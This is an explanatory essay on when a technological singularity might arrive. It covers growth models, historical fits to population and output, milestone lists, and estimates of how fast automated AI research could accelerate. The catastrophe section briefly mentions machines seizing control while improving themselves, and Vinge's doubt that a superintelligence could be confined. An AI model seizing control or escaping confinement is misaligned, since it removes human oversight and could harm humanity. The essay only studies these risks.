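# When a technological singularity might come, and whether catastrophe could come first

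## What a technological singularity is and how a growth model gives it a date

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical progress becomes so fast that present models of growth stop working. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence will cause it, because once machines can design better machines, each improvement speeds up the next. Some of these writers give a date, usually from a growth equation, and a few such equations reach infinity on a particular day. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted the best known of them to world population, and it reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth fast enough to lead to a singularity might also cause a catastrophe that wrecks civilisation first.

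Neither question has an answer until one says what would count as a singularity, and writers have meant quite different things by the word.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the central mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's argument describes a feedback loop but not how fast it would run, so it doesn't give a date for the explosion. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, but that was a separate guess about when the loop would start.

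In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mark a limit to prediction. He argued that minds greater than human ones would create still greater minds on a still shorter time scale, leading to "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that John von Neumann had already used the term, in a remark Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's essay dates the creation of the first superhuman mind to somewhere between 2005 and 2030, but describes what happens a month or two later only by analogy with the rise of humankind.

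In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) uses "singularity" to mean something more gradual, a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. His evidence is a long record of accelerating improvement, above all in computing, and he says explicitly that growth rates will stay finite. The writer Kevin Kelly attacked the argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere but said that its consequences change. When the early Arpanet doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared; ten years later, the same curve went from 10 million to 20 million and transformed far more. This is a fair reply, but if the curve has no special point, nobody can read a date off it alone.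 To get a date, one has to name a level of capability that matters and ask when the curve crosses it.

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. If the solution to a growth equation does this at a definite date, the equation has a *finite-time singularity*, and it must stop describing real growth by that date.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ranked uses of the term by strictness. In the loose sense, ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He placed Good's intelligence explosion between them as the core sense, whether or not it reaches infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), had already complained that people were mixing such ideas together. He argued that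 the strong versions conflict, although the modest versions support one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has to deny both that such minds would make the future unpredictable and that they would speed up progress.

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* identifies nine meanings of the term in the literature: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a disaster of growing complexity, an inflexion point, and infinite progress. These are different events, but several could happen together, which is partly why people confuse them. An inflexion point and infinite progress exclude each other, because growth along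 an S-shaped curve starts to slow at the inflexion point, while infinite progress never slows. D. J. LePoire, whose work Sandberg reviews, fitted an S-shaped curve to the history of physics and put its centre at 1925, so by the inflexion-point definition, the singularity in physics happened about a century ago.

Superintelligence could even arrive without acceleration. Suppose machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. People would notice little for a long time, because they are bad at telling one less-than-human level from another. When machine intelligence then passed through the narrow human range and kept rising, the steady growth would look like a sudden jump. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover.

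### How the growth curves differ

The growth models differ in how the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. Let A be the quantity that grows, such as population, economic output or some measure of AI capability. If A starts at 1 and at first grows by 2% a year, five quite different futures are possible.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In doubly exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially. In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage rate rises as a power of the current level. S-shaped (logistic) growth starts out almost exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling, set at 10 in the table.

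| Type of growth | Increase per year at level A | After 25 years | After 49 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.02 | 1.50 | 1.98 | 3 |
| S-shaped | 0.022 × A × (1 − A/10) | 1.62 | 2.48 | 5.1 |
| Exponential | 0.02 × A | 1.65 | 2.66 | 7.4 |
| Doubly exponential | 0.02 × A × (1 + ln A) | 1.91 | 5.28 | about 595 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.02 × A² | 2.00 | 50 | no value |

After 25 years, all five curves are still between 1.5 and 2, close enough for noisy data to fit several of them. At 49 years, the hyperbola is nearly nineteen times as high as the exponential. The hyperbola reaches infinity at 50 years, so it has no value at 100.

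The doubling times show why. Under linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. On the hyperbola in the table, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. Chalmers describes the same arithmetic for computers. If human-level AI designs the processors and takes two years to double their speed, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the infinite series ends after four years.

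In doubly exponential growth, each doubling also takes less time than the last, but the times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so the curve keeps getting steeper without reaching infinity at any date. *Super-exponential growth*, meaning any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, therefore does not always lead to a singularity.

### Deriving the date

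The general equation for hyperbolic growth is

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and c is a constant. The remaining symbol, ε (epsilon), is the *growth exponent*: the power of its own level by which a quantity's percentage growth rate rises. Dividing both sides by A shows this, because the percentage growth rate comes out as cA^ε. If ε is 0, that rate never changes and growth is exponential. If ε is 1, doubling A doubles the growth rate. Any value above 0, however small, makes the growth hyperbolic.

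To find the date, ask how long A takes to rise by a tiny amount dA. The answer is that amount divided by the speed, or dA/(cA^(1+ε)). Adding up all these small times between the starting level A₀ and some higher level A₁ gives

t = (A₀^(−ε) − A₁^(−ε)) / (cε)

Now let A₁ increase without limit. Its term shrinks to nothing, and what remains is a finite time, 1/(ε × cA₀^ε). But cA₀^ε is simply the percentage growth rate at the start. So the blow-up date, which mathematicians write t*, is

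t* = 1 / (ε × initial growth rate)

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out the same procedure for any rule in which the speed of growth depends on the current level. He adds up the time each small gain takes as the level rises to infinity. The rule produces a singularity if and only if the total is finite.

With initial growth of 2% a year and ε equal to 1, the formula gives a singularity in 1/0.02, or 50 years. Under steady 2% growth, the quantity would double in about 35 years and reach 2.7 times its starting level after 50. The two forecasts start from the same growth rate and differ only in ε, which cannot be inferred from that rate. Lowering ε to 0.5 moves the singularity out to 100 years, and lowering it to 0.1 moves it out to 500. A forecaster who knows today's growth rate exactly, but ε only to within a factor of five, can predict the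 time until the singularity only to within a factor of five.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, put numbers for AI into a model of this kind. The model uses processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, a continuous growth rate of about 46% a year. When machines reach the human level, they take over their own design, and from then on ε is 1. The formula puts the singularity 1/0.46 years after that, or a little over two years. A crude comparison of processing speeds puts the human brain about a hundred times ahead of the best computers, a gap that ordinary exponential growth closes in ten years. The total time to the singularity is therefore about twelve years.

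Kendiukhov offers these figures as an illustration, and they are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. If the comparison with the brain is wrong by a factor of ten, the total shifts by less than five years. The total depends far more on the exponent ε. As ε falls towards zero, the last stretch grows from two years without limit, and Kendiukhov concedes that we cannot tell from the present trend how growth will behave once machines do the designing. There might be an earlier hint if machines began to speed up their own development before they reached the human level and the growth rate started to climb.

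### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Sandberg names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite state of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Chalmers gives the usual objection, which is that relativity and quantum mechanics, or even just a finite supply of energy, would stop the process somewhere, though probably far above the human level.

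The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen reject any growth equation that produces infinite knowledge in finite time. They also reject equations in which knowledge starts from zero at some finite time in the past. Only exponential growth satisfies both rules. Sandberg thinks this asks too much, and he seems right, because a heavily simplified model doesn't have to hold for all of time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and physicists treat these as points where the theories stop applying. A growth model's credibility depends on how well it fits the past and present.

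The blow-up date is therefore only the latest time at which the equation can still hold. By then, something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on the technology or a collapse, must have changed the course of growth. The equation can't be used to predict what that will be or how much sooner it will happen.

Kendiukhov defends the infinite version because it avoids disputes about thresholds. If A passes every finite level before t*, it passes whichever level someone chooses as the mark of a singularity. This guarantee holds only if the equation holds all the way up to that level. It is also less informative when ε is small, because A can pass the level long before t*. In the 50-year example, A reaches a thousand times its starting value about eighteen days before t*, so t* closely approximates the date of thousandfold growth. With ε at 0.1, A reaches that level after about 250 years and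 becomes infinite after 500.

Ord adds that a graph can reach infinity because of the choice of measure, without anything impossible happening. For example, if an AI system stopped making mistakes, its mean time between failures would become infinite, but its reliability would only have risen to 100%. The system might still lack abilities that the measure left out.

### Catastrophe, and what it means to come first

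Catastrophe here means global harm severe enough to halt or reverse civilisation's growth, up to extinction or permanent loss of human control. Recessions and most wars are far less severe.

The growth equations above have no term for events that interrupt growth. Chalmers allows for them by predicting superintelligence only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. A nuclear war that set technology back a long way would be a defeater, and so would a decision not to build the machines. Defeaters and catastrophes overlap, but a successful ban on the research would prevent a singularity without doing anyone much harm, and machines that seized control and kept improving themselves would be a catastrophe but not a defeater. The same proviso applies to blow-up dates, which assume that nothing interrupts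 the growth.

We can now make the question of order exact by choosing a level of capability and a level of harm, then asking which the world reaches first.

The question has to specify both levels, because changing either one can change the answer. Someone might set the capability level at AI that can do all the work of human AI researchers. Chalmers's superintelligence is a much higher level, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and choosing it leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen first. Raising the level of harm, say from a collapse that sets progress back some decades to extinction, makes it less likely that a catastrophe comes first. Two people who agree about everything that will happen in the next century can still give opposite answers if they set the levels differently.

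It is also not obvious which order to hope for. Good's article begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", which implies that delay is dangerous. Good later calls the machine the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted that anyone could confine such a machine, and thought building one could lead to the physical extinction of the human race. On that view, the machine may well come first and cause the catastrophe.

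A singularity may also never come, a possibility Vinge took seriously. In one scenario in his 1993 essay, engineers fail to automate the design work that better hardware needs, performance levels off early in the 2000s, nothing ever "wakes up", and no catastrophe happens. Vinge thought that people would probably remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity requires some quantity to reach infinity. If no real quantity ever does, then any catastrophe, even one ten thousand years off, comes before the singularity. Asking which comes first is therefore useful only for a finite level of capability that AI might actually reach. Even then, the chance that AI reaches that level before a catastrophe cannot exceed the chance that it ever reaches it. Someone who gives AI a 40% chance of ever reaching the level can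 give it at most a 40% chance of doing so before a catastrophe, however soon they think it would happen if it did. The other 60% includes futures without catastrophe, such as Vinge's golden age.

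## Dates read from the history of population and output

The equation behind the date of 13 November 2026 came from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a curve to them. In the usual models of the day, growth slowed as a population became denser, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions and pool their efforts against nature, so a larger population may cope better than a smaller one. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of the population, which makes the growth hyperbolic. A least-squares fit gave

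N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people alive in year t. The growth exponent ε is 1/0.99, or almost exactly 1, and each doubling takes half the time that remains before the date in the brackets. The curve missed the data by about 7% on average, over two thousand years and several technological revolutions.

The authors gave the date an error of 5.5 years either way, so they didn't mean the exact day seriously. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but the choice of the 13th was a joke. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

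Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot wrote "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) to provoke debate about population control, not to forecast an infinite population. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it has for two millennia. Optimists held that technology would always feed more people. The authors agreed, since it always had, and concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They wanted society to hold its population steady with what they called a "peoplo-stat", which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

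The table compares their equation with the actual figures. Those up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and the one for 2020 comes from Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 |
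| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.64 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 |

The equation gives a population that is 7% too low for 1960 and 3.4 times the actual figure for 2020. On 13 November 2026, there were a little over 8 billion people.

The middle rows are surprising because for about thirty years there were more people than the equation predicted. *Science* printed several letters about the article in 1961 and a further piece by its authors, on "projections" and "forecasts", in 1962. Stuart Umpleby lists these in *Papers on World Population*, along with two later checks, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Population was still ahead of schedule in 1987, but David Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1% a year in 1968. The equation gave a rate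 of only 1.7% for that year, so the population had built up a lead, which it did not lose until the 1990s. Checking only the totals in 1987 would therefore not have revealed that the equation had stopped working some twenty years earlier.

Yakovenko refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He plots 1/N because, on a hyperbola with ε equal to 1, it falls in a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000, the data lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030, only a few years from the original date. After 2000, they curve above the line. Before 1700, they follow a much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. The 1960 paper extended its law over two thousand years, but the law describes only about three hundred of them. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels.

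Instead of infinity, he projects a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations' 2024 medium forecast puts the peak in the mid-2080s. His peak already looks too low. The World Bank series he used has 8.06 billion people in mid-2023, and at about 75 million more a year, the total would have passed 8.23 billion during 2025.

### Why population left the curve

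In the 1960 equation, the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the equation's predicted date, which gives 1.5% in 1960 and 14% in 2020. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so 14% growth would require each of them to have a child more than once every two years. The equation was therefore bound to fail before 2026, even with unlimited food. But birth rates began to fall long before growth reached this biological limit.

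The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His simplest model has two halves. In the first, people work a fixed amount of land, and their output is

Y = A × N^α

where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1, because extra hands on the same land add less and less. Output per head therefore falls as people multiply. As in Malthus, the population grows until output per head is down to subsistence, which makes N proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). An improvement in technology leads to more people, each as poor as before. If α is two thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

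The second half of the model is about ideas. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone else can copy it. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of N = gN / (1 − α)

where g measures inventiveness per person. This is hyperbolic growth with ε equal to 1, as in the 1960 fit, but now each step has a reason: more people have more ideas, and more ideas feed more people.

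Kremer also tested his mechanism against a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If his mechanism is right, the places that started with more land and more people should have advanced faster. By 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect these regions, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. Five cases can't prove much, but this ranking is hard to explain if technology improves at a rate that doesn't depend on population.

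More output no longer leads to more people. As countries grew richer, families began to have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition, so better technology now mostly makes people richer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that this change, together with the theory that growth produces new technology, can explain why world output accelerated over ten thousand years, yet income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. On this account, the old acceleration returns only if more output can again produce more minds, for instance artificial ones.

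### Fits to economic output

Since population growth has slowed, later writers have looked more to the economy. Johansen and Sornette, two geophysicists, used both. They took population from year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period, and stock indices, including a Dow Jones series reconstructed back to 1790. They first fitted a plain power-law curve to population, which gave a date of 2078. They thought this unreliable because the historical figures wander above and below the curve. When they added waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches, the best fit moved to 2056. A second solution, nearly as acceptable, gave 2079.

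To test the date, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the population data, dropping a few of the earliest or latest points or adding an estimate for 1999. Seven versions gave dates within 2052 ± 10, their main result. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a clearly different answer. This is worrying because that version is the closest to a genuine forecast, made without knowledge of the following decades. The curve with waves also has seven adjustable parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that the population series has few points, so one would expect a closer fit whether or not the waves are real.

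Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They took this as a sign that the singularity was near, since friction and finite size smooth out every singularity in nature. A spinning coin, for example, rattles faster and faster as it settles, and then stops. They could be right, but if a speed-up and a slowdown both support the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Their stock market fit was easier to test. It put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

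The agreement between the dates from population and output, which also impressed them, is weaker evidence than it looks. As Roodman explains, most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so historians' estimates of early output are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a constant. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) makes the related point that, over the whole period up to the 1970s, world output would have grown hyperbolically even if each person's surplus above subsistence had never changed, because population was growing hyperbolically.

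Roodman's own forecast is the most careful of the group. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Earlier authors had fitted a smooth curve to such numbers and treated deviations from it as error. He borrowed a type of model from finance in which random shocks occur at every moment and have lasting effects, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical version, gives an estimate of 0.55 for the growth exponent ε, with a standard error of 0.05.

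He then ran the fitted model forward thousands of times from a start in 10,000 BCE. Output exploded before 3000 BCE in one run, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median year of explosion was 1527. When he started from the actual level of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That last number isn't credible, and Roodman doesn't believe it. His range accounts for random shocks and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. He tested for this by fitting the model only to data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell within the model's predicted range of outcomes. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the highs and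 lows should be scattered at random. Instead, growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

The last of these misses has a large effect on the date. With ε at 0.55, the blow-up formula puts the explosion in 2047 only if the world economy was already growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.6% a year. The fitted model's growth rate is based on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has grown recently. Using the actual rate in the formula, with everything else the same and shocks ignored, moves the singularity from 2047 to about 2070.

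A theoretical argument supports Roodman. Robert Solow's standard growth model produces steady growth because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, set outside the model. Suppose instead that people invest part of output in technology as well as in labour, capital and skills. Start with one unit of each, producing one unit of output, and let all four double in the first generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Four times the output allows four times the investment, so each input rises from 2 to 6 in the next generation, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth accelerates, and in continuous time such a system reaches infinity in a finite time.

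So acceleration follows fairly naturally from ordinary economics, and steady growth needs an extra assumption. The weak point in the example is the assumption that a richer economy produces more workers, which was true for most of history but stopped being true with the demographic transition. Without that link, technology and capital would have to reinforce each other strongly enough to cause explosive growth by themselves, and a century or more of steady growth in the richest countries suggests that they don't.

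The economist Robin Hanson read the same history differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his model, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the main events rather than small deviations from a hyperbolic trend. Roodman describes how Hanson fitted two million years of output as a sum of exponential curves, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate. The faster modes start so small that they go unnoticed for ages before they dominate output. From the gaps between past modes, Hanson estimated when the next might start and how fast it might be, and he suggested that the economy might then double in a matter of days.

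This model reaches infinity only if one revolution follows another without end. It also fits the last century better, because growth within a mode is supposed to be steady. For the same reason, today's growth rate is almost no help in predicting when the next mode will begin. Any estimate has to rely on the intervals between past transitions, and there have been only a handful of those.

### Lists of milestones

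A third group of dates comes from the timing of major events rather than from population or output. Kurzweil charted such events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, and showed that the gaps between them kept shrinking. One of his charts used a list of 27 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently made a list of about 20 events, beginning with the origin of life.

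Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year, and fitted a hyperbola to it. For the Modis list, he got

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

and for Panov's a very similar curve that reaches infinity in 2027. Kurzweil himself had called the trend exponential and set his singularity in 2045. The fit to the Modis list is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999. Korotayev nevertheless expects no explosion. He thinks the date marks an inflexion point, after which development will slow down.

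A fit this good over ten billion years should raise suspicion. Under the formula, the wait for the next milestone is always 1/2.054, or just under half, of the time left until 2029, so each milestone is about half as far from the present as the one before it. The Modis list roughly follows this pattern, with entries at 4 billion, 2 billion and 1 billion years ago, and much later at 225, 100 and 50 years ago.

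People in any period would tend to list more milestones from recent times, because they know recent history in more detail and think it more important. A scholar in 1500 who named a few events from the last century, a few from the last millennium and a few since the Creation would have found a singularity not long after 1500. The acceleration may still be real, since agriculture did come long after stone tools and long before steam engines, but the date of the singularity may reflect when the author made the list.

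### How the data and the method move the date

Bellina and colleagues refitted population, output and both lists of milestones, which makes it possible to compare dates from similar data.

| Fit | Data | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, from year 0 to the 1950s | 2027 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | Population, 0–1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population, 0–1998 | 2052 ± 10 |
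| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BCE–1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700–2000 | 2030 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000–2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 2047 ± 16 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Output, 700–2018 | 2048 ± 0.4 |
| Korotayev | Modis milestones | 2029 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis milestones | 2058 ± 18 |
| Korotayev | Panov's milestones | 2027 |
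| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's milestones | 2016 ± 3 |

Many of these dates lie outside one another's error ranges, although several are based on nearly the same data. The ranges mostly show how tightly the data fix a date once somebody has chosen the equation. Bellina and colleagues, for example, give an error of only 0.6 years for their date of 2084, but they set ε to 1 and forced the curve to pass exactly through the population of 2020, which left only one number to estimate. Their curve implies that the population grows by about 120 million people a year, but the real increase is about 75 million.

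The estimated dates vary partly because a change in the date can be offset by a change in the exponent. Johansen and Sornette fixed the singularity in turn at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found an acceptable curve each time. A later date needs a curve that climbs more steeply, but the noise in the data hides the difference. The early data don't help much, because some of the figures are guesses. Roodman quotes the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many of these studies use, as admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

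The starting year matters because the acceleration was uneven. A fit that begins in 1700 covers only the fast stretch and gives an early date. The final year matters because growth has since slowed, so each new decade of data tends to make the estimated date later. The problem is greatest for Panov's list, which ends with the collapse of communism. Bellina and colleagues used it to date the singularity to 2016, nine years before their paper came out.

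A hyperbola fitted to almost any growing quantity will have a singularity at some date. Suppose something grows at exactly 2% a year forever. A hyperbola with ε equal to 1, fitted to its present level and growth rate, puts the singularity 50 years away. The same fit a century later again puts it 50 years away. Finding a date is therefore no evidence of hyperbolic growth. To test for hyperbolic growth, we can check whether the date stays the same as new data come in.

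Von Foerster and colleagues ran a version of this test. They calculated that Charlemagne, given their equation and the population data of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. (Bellina and colleagues retell this as a doomsday 300 years after Charlemagne, but the 300 years are the margin of error.) This convergence is less impressive than it sounds, because the error had to shrink as the date approached. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before 2026 and Napoleon about 200, so the error was always some 15 to 25% of the time remaining. Yakovenko's result for data before 1700 implies a much larger error. By his curve, Elizabeth's advisers would have been about 1,100 years out.

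The singularity date predicted from population growth has not held steady since 1960. The fit to data ending in the 1950s gives 2027, and the fit to data ending in 2020 gives 2084. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the predicted date has moved 57 years later in about 60 years, much as it would have if growth had been exponential all along.

Bellina and colleagues add an objection that applies even to perfect data. People, inventions and milestones come in whole numbers, and a model that moves in steps has no singularity. Each step adds a finite amount to a finite total, so the model gives a finite value for any year, including years after the supposed singularity. Their stepwise model places the next two Modis milestones around 2045 and 2065, the second of which is after the continuous version's singularity in 2058.

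Growth calculated in yearly steps never reaches infinity, but it can still explode within a few years of the date when the continuous curve becomes infinite. The earlier hyperbola starts at 1 and reaches infinity after 50 years. Calculated in yearly steps, it is only about 18 after 50 years, but it is over a million after 57 years and over 20 billion after 58.

Whether a model reaches a singularity also depends on whether time or quantity moves in steps. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman study a model in which people combine existing goods into new ones. They count the goods in whole numbers but let a new one appear at any moment. If no goods ever disappear, the number still reaches infinity in a finite time, with probability 1. In the other models, the fixed length of the time step prevents a singularity.

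The more useful finding of Bellina and colleagues may be that many different processes lead to a hyperbola. They get one for population by assuming that growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, and one for the rate of milestones by letting old innovations combine in any number. We therefore can't infer from a good fit which process is at work, or whether it will continue. The number of American patents, the most direct record of invention in their data, has grown exponentially since about 1860, a pattern that has no singularity.

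### Economic signs of an approach

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy should look like as it approaches a singularity, which avoided the problem of fitting a date to ancient history. If computers and software can increasingly replace workers, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

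Nordhaus checked these signs mainly against American data, and most of them were missing. Capital's share of income had risen, and so had information technology's share of the capital stock. But productivity growth hadn't picked up, and the trends that pointed towards a singularity were so slow that he concluded it was still many decades off.

His tests have a clear advantage over the curves because they check a mechanism and can give a negative result, but they are slow to register a change. His data end before the present generation of AI systems, and they describe the whole economy, of which AI research is a very small part. AI systems could speed up their own development for some time before the effect was large enough to appear in national productivity figures.

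## How fast AI research could speed itself up

Only a few thousand people do AI research at the leading companies. Economists have begun to model this research separately by taking an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for the whole economy and replacing the economy's technology with AI software.

### An equation for ideas

In Jones's equation, progress depends on how much effort goes into research and on how much researchers have already found:

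dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, which includes algorithms, training data and anything else that lets developers get more out of the same chips. E is research effort, which for now means people.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is probably lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate work or wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 62%.

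The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a constant staff, the growth rate is divided by 2^β each time A doubles. If β is 1, it halves with each doubling, so software improves by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage.

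Suppose a company doubles its staff once and then stops hiring. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ. It then falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles, so it returns to its old value after λ/β doublings. The *returns ratio*, r = λ/β, is therefore the number of doublings of software quality gained per doubling of research effort.

As long as humans do the research, a high r doesn't make software improve explosively, because better software doesn't produce more people. Steady growth requires an ever larger research workforce. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

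### When the researchers are AI systems

After full automation of AI research, better software does produce more researchers. If a new version needs half the computing power to do the same work, the company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with the growth exponent ε equal to λ − β. ε is positive exactly when r is above 1. At r = 1.5, one doubling of software doubles the research effort, which is enough to support one and a half doublings at the old growth rate. Software has only doubled once, so the growth rate rises. At r = 0.7, the extra effort doesn't make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and growth slows. At r = 1, growth is exponential.

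Kremer's loop of people and ideas has the same form, but a new generation takes decades to grow up, while a company can copy software in minutes.

The new workforce would also be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

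### A tenfold speed-up in about 17 months

The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging over the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and ε is 0.39.

Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The first takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone is improving the efficiency of AI training. The growth rate is ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take 17 months in total. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

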